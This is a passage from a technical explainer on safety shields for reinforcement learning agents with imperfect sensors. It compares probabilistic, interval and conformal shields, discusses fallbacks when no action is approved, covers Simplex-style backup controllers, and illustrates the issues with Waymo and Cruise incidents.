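Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simple games, with two versions of each. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid without stepping into a fire. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent drives around a track without going onto the grass. The sensors were small neural networks, which the researchers trained until they were more than 99% accurate on 100 test images.

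They compared their shield with one that blocks actions outright. The blocking shield needed yes-or-no inputs, so they rounded each reading, turning a 40% chance of fire into "no fire". The table shows violations during 600,000 training steps, averaged over five runs. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and differs between games.

| Game | No shield | Blocking shield | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
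| Stars, version 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, version 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The averages are 0.78 with no shield, 0.55 with the blocking shield and 0.33 with the probabilistic logic shield, which also earned slightly more reward than either. (The paper's text gives reductions of 51.3% and 24.5%, but the averages in its table imply 58% and 41%.) But in Pacman, agents with the probabilistic logic shield still committed about 70% as many violations as agents with no shield. The comparison is also tilted toward the new method, because rounding at 50% makes the blocking shield lax. A cautious designer could count any reading above 5% as a fire.

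In Car Racing, agents with the blocking shield drove onto the grass more often than agents with no shield, even with perfect sensors. The problem was the rules, which cover the grass and the chosen action but not the car's speed, so they can allow a turn that comes too late. The new method avoided most of these violations, mainly through the training penalty. With perfect sensors, the penalty alone brought violations on the two tracks down to 0.14 and 0.20, while reweighting alone left them at 0.58 and 0.32. In Stars and Pacman, reweighting reduced violations more than the penalty did.

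### Probabilities and rules can both be wrong

The proof that reweighting never reduces safety uses the shield's own estimates of how safe each action is. If these estimates rate the more dangerous action as safer, reweighting makes that action more likely.

The estimates depend on the sensors being well calibrated, which is different from being accurate. When a calibrated sensor gives a reading of 10%, an obstacle is present 10% of the time. Suppose an obstacle is present half the time at that reading. The program computes that accelerating is safe with probability 0.91, but the true probability is 0.55. A car that was equally likely to accelerate or brake now accelerates 48% of the time. Its real risk of a crash is 21%, compared with a calculated risk of 4%.

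The program also treats separate readings as independent. A car that can swerve either way is trapped only if obstacles block both sides. If each side has a 10% chance of being blocked, the program calculates a 1% chance of being trapped. But if a queue of traffic blocks either both sides or neither, the true chance is 10%.

A shield with incomplete rules can score well on compliance and still produce unwanted results. In one of Chatterji and Acar's simulated games, two agents get the highest reward by hunting a stag together, and an agent that hunts alone receives a penalty. A shield with a rule that agents should cooperate when both were near a stag scored 0.96 out of 1 for compliance. It raised rewards about fivefold, but penalties for hunting alone also rose, from 5.5 to 14.3 per episode. Chatterji and Acar warn that such rules get difficult to write by hand in complex, changing settings.

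The program is also limited in how far ahead it can look. Yang and colleagues tried longer horizons in Pacman, where each extra step requires more sensors and a larger program.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of compiled program | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

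*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by shielding whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The method multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps and averages the product over the ways the manoeuvre could unfold. A manoeuvre of three steps, each 90% safe, is 73% safe. A neural network learns these values from experience, so nobody has to write down how the surroundings change.

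On a simulated street map where the agent involuntarily repeats its last move 30% of the time, this led to 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the network was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned along with the agent. Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so their experiments test how well the shield looks ahead but not how well it handles perception errors. Multiplying across steps also assumes that the danger at each step is independent of the others, which would be wrong for a camera in fog.

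### A threshold on the belief

A probabilistic logic shield uses only the current readings. A belief also takes account of earlier observations and actions, and a shield can compare it with a threshold. An action's score is the total probability of the states in which a perfect-perception shield would permit it:

φ(a) = Σ b(s), over all states s where a is permitted.

The shield approves the action if φ(a) is at least β. In the drone example, flying east scores 0.84, so a shield with β = 0.8 permits it and one with β = 0.9 doesn't. If the percentages were reversed, the score would be 0.16 and both shields would block it. As long as the belief is accurate, at most a fraction 1 − β of approvals are harmful, meaning that the shield would have blocked the action if it had known the true state.

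Shields for agents that plan with beliefs have existed since at least 2021, when *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* used rules from human experts to block unexpected actions by such a planner. This improved the planner's performance in two test domains.

To compute a belief, the system needs to know how often each state produces each observation. Engineers can estimate these rates from labelled images, but the estimates will be somewhat wrong, and errors can build up as the system repeatedly updates its belief. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal, replaces each estimated rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind that robust shields use for transitions. The shield tracks a range of beliefs that includes every belief the intervals allow, and approves an action only if its score is at least β throughout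 that range.

### Two corridors and a red sign

Suppose that in the earlier example with two corridors, the sign (red in corridor J, green in corridor K) is now next to the doorways, so the robot can see it from cell 2. Turning right there is safe in J but leads to the staircase in K. The numbers below come from a two-state example by Scarbro and Mangal.

At first, the robot's belief that it is in J can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The robot stays where it is and takes a picture, and the camera reports a red sign. The engineers have these intervals for the camera:

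| True corridor | Probability of reporting red | Probability of reporting green |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| K | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Since the two probabilities in each row must add up to 1, the limits for green narrow those for red. In J, the camera reports red with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and in K with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Write b for the old belief in J, and r_J and r_K for the probabilities of reporting red in each corridor. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in J is

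b′ = b · r_J / (b · r_J + (1 − b) · r_K).

This is lowest when b and r_J are as low as possible and r_K is as high as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13 ≈ 0.538.

With the opposite choices, the new belief in J is 0.54 / 0.62 = 27/31 ≈ 0.871, so it ranges from 0.538 to 0.871. Turning right is safe only in J, so its worst-case score is the lower end of that range, 7/13. A shield therefore permits the turn with β = 0.5 but blocks it with β = 0.6. A single-belief shield that used the middle of each range would compute a belief of 0.73 and permit the turn even with β = 0.7.

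More pictures can settle whether to allow the turn. If the camera reads red every time, the worst-case score rises to 0.67 after two pictures, 0.78 after three and just over 0.95 after six. A belief-support shield would never allow the turn. But the calculation assumes independent errors, so six pictures taken in the same dim light may provide little more evidence than one.

### Updating the range in larger models

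The exact range is much harder to find when there are more than two states. In the ordinary update, the system first uses the transition probabilities to calculate y(s), the probability that its last action has taken it to state s. It then multiplies y(s) by w(s), the probability of the new observation in s, to get u(s). Finally, it divides each u(s) by the sum of u over all states.

When the old belief and the observation rates can all vary, the set of possible results can have a complicated shape, and the number of worst cases to check grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal's shield therefore keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. It finds each limit by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently but that can't contain products of unknowns.

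The update contains such a product, since u(s) = y(s) · w(s). The shield replaces it with inequalities. If y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) can't be negative, and so

u ≥ L·w + w⁻·y − L·w⁻.

The right-hand side has no product of unknowns, because L and w⁻ are fixed numbers. The other limits on y and w give three similar inequalities. Together, the four inequalities allow every true product and some values that are not true products, so the resulting range may be too wide but is never too narrow. The shield removes the division by rescaling all the unknowns so that the u(s) add up to a fixed number. It then solves a last linear program to find the belief within the limits that gives a proposed action its lowest score.

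Scarbro and Mangal estimated this extra caution on a taxiing benchmark by comparing the shield's worst-case scores with the lowest scores they could find by sampling beliefs. The estimate is rough because sampling can miss the worst belief. The shield's scores were on average about 0.05 lower when the sampled observation rates could change at every step, and 0.06 lower when they stayed fixed during a run. A shield with β = 0.9 may therefore block an action whose true worst-case score is 0.93.

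### What the interval shield guarantees

If the true observation rates lie within the intervals, every approved action has a probability of at least β of being permitted in the true state. Suppose also that a permitted action keeps the system in a safe set of states with probability at least γ. Each step then preserves safety with probability at least βγ, and over H steps

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H.

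The whole statement holds with confidence λ, the probability that the labelled data produced intervals that all contain their true rates. With 16 states and 16 possible observations, there are 256 rates, so for λ = 0.95 the probability that any given interval misses its true rate can be only about 0.0002.

With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 36%. This corresponds to the earlier bound for a probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.05. As with that shield, guaranteeing a 95% probability of staying safe would require a far stricter threshold, which few actions are likely to pass when the state is uncertain.

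Actual results were better than the guarantee. On the taxiing benchmark with β = 0.95, 66% of runs avoided failure, compared with the guaranteed 36%. On a grid with obstacles and a 25-step limit, the figures were 94% and 28%. These results count a run as avoiding failure if the shield ran out of approved actions, although the theorem assumes that the agent always has one.

The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are exact and that the system starts in the safe set. It also covers only finite models, so a designer who divides continuous positions into cells has to account separately for the error this introduces.

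The remaining condition is that the observation rates stay within their intervals during use. Separate intervals for each state protect against changes in how often the agent visits each state, but not against fog, which changes the rates themselves. The intervals may include the new rates, but as with the measurements of summer wind, collecting more data under the original conditions narrows the intervals without accounting for such a change.

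A designer can instead ask how much change a system can tolerate. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the observation rates can move before a finished policy's expected performance might fall below a required level. Allowing a larger change can never improve the worst case, so a computer can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Suppose a robot takes three pictures of the sign, accepts the majority reading, and has to be right 90% of the time. If each picture is independently 95% reliable, the robot easily meets the requirement, and it still does until reliability falls to about 80%.

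Kraske and colleagues treat a fixed sensor error separately from one that varies with the system's history. The varying case takes polynomial time to compute, while the fixed case may take exponential time. Scarbro and Mangal also let the error rates vary at every step, partly to avoid recalculating the whole history. Kraske and colleagues' method worked on problems with tens of thousands of states, but it analyses a fixed policy and doesn't block actions while the system is running.

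### Four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four small simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet, in which an aircraft has to stay near the centreline while taxiing. It has 16 states and 16 observations, with error rates based on data from a real taxiing system.
- Obstacle, in which an agent crosses a grid without hitting obstacles. It has 50 states but only three observations.
- CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. It has 82 states and 82 observations.
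- Refuel, in which an agent must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel. It has 344 states and 29 observations. The researchers hid the fuel warning and the crash signal, because a trained agent could solve the original task almost perfectly without a shield.

In each task, a neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions. If the shield blocked a proposed action, it chose a permitted one at random. If it could permit no action, the run ended and counted as stuck.

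The researchers compared the interval shield with four others. The single-belief shield uses the best estimate of each rate. The sampling shield tracks up to 500 possible beliefs instead of calculating limits. A third shield uses only the current observation, and the fourth is the belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues. Every shield except the belief-support shield has a threshold, and the researchers tried nine values for each. For each shield with a threshold, the table uses the value that led to the fewest failures. It shows the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck or finished safely.

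| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | impractical | impractical |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
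| Belief support | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | impractical |

In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, so the shields that could run all did about equally well, and the simplest was good enough. In Obstacle, 50 states share three observations, so the current observation gives little information about which action is safe, and a shield that ignores history or probabilities blocks almost every action. A belief helps because many states are unlikely given the past actions and observations. TaxiNet has as many observations as states, but the camera is wrong often enough that several states remain plausible after each reading.

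The interval shield was therefore most useful when observations were ambiguous and the model was small. On TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. The researchers found it impractical for CartPole, which has 82 states, and Refuel, which has 344. The sampling shield could run on all four tasks and took 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel. However, it can miss the worst belief and has no proof of safety.

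The interval shield's advantage also depends on how bad it is to get stuck. With a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the single-belief shield failed on 36% of TaxiNet runs, got stuck on only 1% and finished 63% safely. Compared with that setting, the interval shield had 10.5 fewer failures and 20.5 more stuck runs per 100. It is the better choice only if a failure is at least about twice as bad as getting stuck, which may well be true for an aircraft that can stop safely.

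On Refuel, the shield that used only the current observation did best with a low threshold. With β = 0.5, it finished 97% of runs safely and failed on 3%, while the single-belief shield finished 62% and failed on 0.5%. The network proposing the actions had learned to use its last ten observations and actions to avoid danger, so a lenient shield probably did well because it rarely interfered.

The differences on TaxiNet are uncertain. The 95% intervals for the failure rates are 20–32% for the interval shield and 29–43% for the single-belief shield, and the researchers chose each threshold using the same runs they report. In a further TaxiNet experiment with β = 0.9, they varied the width of the intervals and looked for unfavourable observation rates. The interval shield's lowest failure rate was 27%, with 19.5% of runs stuck, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the single-belief shield.

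For the results in the table, the researchers drew the observation rates at random from within the intervals. They also searched for rates that would cause many failures. Under those rates, the interval shield failed on 27% of TaxiNet runs and got stuck on 34.5%, while the single-belief shield failed on 37.5% and got stuck on 14%. The search was fairly small and targeted the interval shield where that shield could run. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield failed less often under the rates chosen to cause failures than under random ones. None of these tests used rates outside the intervals, so they don't show how the interval shield would behave if its main assumption were false. The published results compare the shields only with each other, not with the same agent without a shield.

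### Comparison with the conformal shield

Scarbro and Mangal separately compared the belief-based shields on TaxiNet with the conformal shield that Scarbro and colleagues had developed. This comparison used the simulated camera data from the conformal study, so its figures differ from those in the table above. The conformal shield received the network's prediction sets, while the belief-based shields received its single best guesses.

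| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At its highest confidence level, the conformal shield had the lowest failure rate, but it blocked nearly everything. It got stuck in 171 of its 200 runs, and 25 of the other 29 failed. At 95% confidence it never got stuck, but three quarters of the runs failed. The single-belief shield finished the most runs safely. The interval shield had fewer failures but got stuck three times as often.

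The conformal shield probably did poorly because it considers each image separately and treats every state in its set alike. A belief-based shield can combine several weak observations, and a state with a probability of 1% barely affects an action's score. The experiment assumed that the calibration data remained valid once the shield was on, so it doesn't show which shield would work better if conditions changed. The experiment may also be smaller than reported, because the paper gives 200 runs for every setting, but its uncertainty ranges for the belief-based shields are as wide as 100 runs would produce.

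## What should a shield do when it can approve no action?

A shield can run out of permitted actions because an assumption has failed and the system has left the winning region. For example, if an unmodelled gust blows the drone into 4A, an absolute shield permits no action. It can also run out because it has too little information, as when the camera narrowed the drone's position only to 2A, 3A or 4A. In that case, the drone may be in 2A with nothing wrong.

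The two situations call for different responses, and a shield can often tell them apart by checking each candidate state separately. If some candidates have permitted actions, better information may let the shield approve one. If none has, the drone is in danger whichever state it is in. The choice of response can matter a great deal, since the share of runs that got stuck in the tests described earlier ranged from none to all.

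### Stuck with perfect information

A shield can also lead an agent into a stuck state when its model and its readings are both correct. Suppose the drone is hovering at A, beside the mouth of a canyon. It can stay at A or fly in, but once it is inside, the wind carries it onwards whatever it does:

A → B → C → D → cliff

The shield calculates risk over the next three steps. Flying into the canyon takes the drone to B, C and D, so the risk is zero and the shield permits it. At B, the next three steps end at the cliff, so every action has a risk of 100% and the shield blocks them all. With a horizon of four steps, it would have kept the drone out of the canyon.

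A longer horizon doesn't always help. Suppose the risk threshold is 10%, and an action leads to safety 1% of the time and otherwise to a state where every action carries a risk of 10.1%. The first action's risk is 0.99 × 0.101, just under 10%, so the shield permits it, and 99% of the time the agent reaches a state where the shield can approve no action. Scarbro and colleagues show that other probabilities can bring the chance of getting stuck arbitrarily close to 100%. For a particular system, though, designers can calculate how often this will happen and adjust the horizon or the threshold before they use the shield.

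### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold supports a bound on the risk of a whole run only if the agent never gets stuck. If a fallback takes over in stuck states, the designer has to add the probability of getting stuck to the bound, unless they know something about how safe the fallback is.

Jansen and colleagues avoid empty lists with a relative threshold. If r(a) is the risk of action a and r_min is the risk of the safest action in the same state, their shield permits a when

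δ · r(a) ≤ r_min,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits an action with an 80% risk if the safest one has a 40% risk, and blocks an action with a 0.3% risk if the safest one has a 0.1% risk. It is therefore strictest where there is least danger. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield can permit a series of choices that no agent within the overall risk limit would make.

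The "optimistic" shield also always leaves an action, but it tracks the risk taken so far. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, which leaves room for 0.1 more. The first gamble adds 0.09. The second would add another 0.081, allowing for the 10% chance that the run has already ended badly, so the shield then permits only the safe action. This keeps the total risk at 0.19, within the limit.

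This doesn't work in every model, because the account covers only the path the agent took. In the coin-flip example with a limit of 0.5, the fatal action counts as 0.5 against the limit in either room, so the shield permits it in both, and an agent that takes it whichever room it is in is certain to end badly.

### Excluding dead ends in advance

Carr and colleagues note that shields for avoid specifications may block every action, so they use reach-avoid shields, which always permit at least one action until the agent reaches the goal. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also says that one purpose of a shield is to keep the agent out of dead ends. But as the imaginary updraft in the courtyard showed, a shield can let the agent into a dead end if its model includes even one transition that doesn't exist.

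The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has a similar property, which they call non-blocking. Every choice the shield permits leads only to situations where it permits at least one more, whichever of the allowed transition probabilities are the true ones. If the safety requirement is impossible to meet, the designer finds out before the run starts, which is a better time to decide whether to relax it than during the run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the requirement in such cases, where possible.

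These methods remove the stuck states that the model predicts. The shield still needs a fallback in case something happens that the model excludes. The table lists the assumptions behind the main options.

| Fallback | What must be true of the surroundings | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | There is room to stop, and standing still is safe | Where it will come to rest |
| Land or pull over | The way there and the place itself are clear | Its position and what is nearby |
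| Take another reading | Waiting is safe | Something new, so the next reading must not repeat the last error |
| Ask a person | There is time to wait for an answer | How to reach someone who understands the situation better |
| Take the least risky action | The model ranks the actions correctly | The true state, or a set that contains it |
| Switch to a backup controller | That controller can still recover | Its state, accurately enough to switch in time |

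### Stopping and asking for help

Stopping is attractive because a system can do it without planning. Pranger and Könighofer mention braking as a simple replacement action for post-shields. For the train in Feng and colleagues' work, full braking is a proven fallback, but the proof covers only states where the train has enough track left to stop.

Stopping can also be dangerous. In October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo taxi that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It could not continue and there was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), four vehicles passed it safely. After more than two minutes, a car trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers reported back pain.

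The article reviewed 78 serious crashes involving Waymo's cars and found that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. Stopping therefore has its own risks, which a model should include. This is not an argument against caution in general, since Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

A fallback that works for one vehicle may also cause trouble when many use it at once. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, describes a power cut that put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, which is standard procedure, but clusters of cars ended up motionless at intersections.

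Handing over to a person works only if that person has better information. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus without a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these details from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The NTSB also counted five other vehicles that passed the bus.

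The car's first response was right, and asking for help led it to a worse one. A safer rule would let the remote assistant add restrictions but require stronger evidence to lift one. Human error may not explain the other cases in which Waymo's cars passed school buses. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after reports of such cases continued, federal regulators were investigating whether the company's software fix had worked. The investigation covered nearly 2,900 cars.

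### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. An engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The next month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

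The car had no synthesised shield, and it pulled over because it was programmed to do so after a collision, not because it had no approved actions left. But a shield's fallback could fail in the same way. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision because it clears the road, but it is the worst thing to do when a person is under the car. On the freeway, staying put was the dangerous choice. The right fallback depends on the state, and a shield may be unable to approve any action because it doesn't know the state.

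One of the agents that Scarbro and colleagues simulate suggests a way to choose. It looks at a set C of candidate states and picks the action whose highest risk in any of them is lowest:

minimise over a: max over s in C of risk(s, a).

They apply this rule to permitted actions, but a designer could also use it when there are none. Suppose that staying put after a collision carries a 1% risk whatever has happened. Pulling over carries a 0.1% risk after a side collision but is certain to cause serious harm if someone is under the car. Under the rule, the car stays put even if a person under it is very unlikely, provided that possibility is still in the set. If the software has already concluded that it was a side collision, the car pulls over.

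The shield also relies on its model to choose the least risky action. If an unmodelled gust pushed the drone into 4A, the model may also be wrong about the wind in the next cell. Scarbro and colleagues do not study which fallback to use, but they suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning that continued autonomous operation is risky.

### Keeping a backup controller ready

The Simplex architecture, an older idea from control engineering, prepares the fallback first and lets the main controller act only while the fallback would still work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as a high-performance main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The main controller can be a learning agent.

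The monitor relies on a set of recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as safe states from which the backup controller keeps the system within the set forever. This set is usually smaller than the winning region, which contains every state from which some safe strategy exists, because the backup controller may not follow such a strategy. However, the backup controller always gives the system a definite action to take.

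A common method is to switch before the system reaches the edge of the set, leaving a margin for how far it could move before the next check. At 20 metres per second, the train with weak brakes needs 286 metres to stop, or 336 if the main controller first accelerates for a second. If the monitor checks once a second and ignores the controller's proposed action, the train has to start braking when 336 metres are left. This loses some performance, because the train could safely hold its speed for another second with only 306 metres left.

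If the rails are wet and the train actually needs 400 metres, the switch comes too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that switching rules computed in advance are only as reliable as the calculations behind them. The monitor also has to know where the train is. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, where the backup should use different algorithms or sensors, since a second camera is little help in fog.

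Some versions don't require a verified backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the system approves a new command only if it comes with a plan for reaching safety afterwards. If the next check fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But a stored plan is safe only if the surroundings develop as assumed in the check.

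### Recovery with learned dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a backup controller with a model of how the system moves, learned from experience. The designer supplies a simple backup controller that steers the system towards a point of balance, such as a pole standing upright. The designer also supplies an invariant set, a safe region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. The learned model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction.

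At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent acted once and the backup controller then took over for N steps. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with probability at least 1 − ε. The shield allows the agent's action if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and it should be able to recover because the previous action passed the same test. A larger N gives it more time to recover, which makes the shield less restrictive, but the predictions take longer to compute.

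If a run starts in the invariant set, the failure probabilities of its T steps add up to at most Tε. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 90%. Checking such a small risk would take about 46,000 simulated futures per decision, but this method calculates the regions directly. The bound holds only if the learned model's margins of error are reliable and its errors are close to normally distributed. The designer must also know how noisy the sensors are and how large the disturbances can be.

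Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. For four of these tasks, the table compares the shield with PPO-Lagrangian, a learning method that penalises violations but has no backup controller. Safety is the probability of staying safe, measured at the end of training.

| Task | Return with shield | Safety with shield | Guaranteed safety | Return with PPO-Lagrangian | Safety with PPO-Lagrangian |
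|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7 | 100% | 98% | 171.0 | 81% |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 | 100% | 90% | 73.2 | 88% |
| Steer around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 98% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 624 | 0% |

(The paper gives a per-step risk of 0.00001 for its table, but the guarantee for the hopping robot matches the 0.0001 stated in its text.)

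The shield had a perfect safety record at the end of training on all ten tasks. On seven of them, counting two ties, it also earned the highest return of any method with a perfect record. Two of the competing methods had the same record, but they used the exact equations of motion and ran without noise or disturbances. The shielded agent committed violations early in training, before the learned model was reliable, so the guarantee doesn't cover the period when a learning agent is most likely to try something dangerous.

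The hopping robot's 1,000 points are the full reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps and include nothing for moving forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller was in charge throughout. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of its invariant set, which is hard to enlarge for complex robots. They also built the hopping robot's backup controller from the simulator's physics. For a real robot, someone would have to supply the physics and check it before the agent had learned anything.
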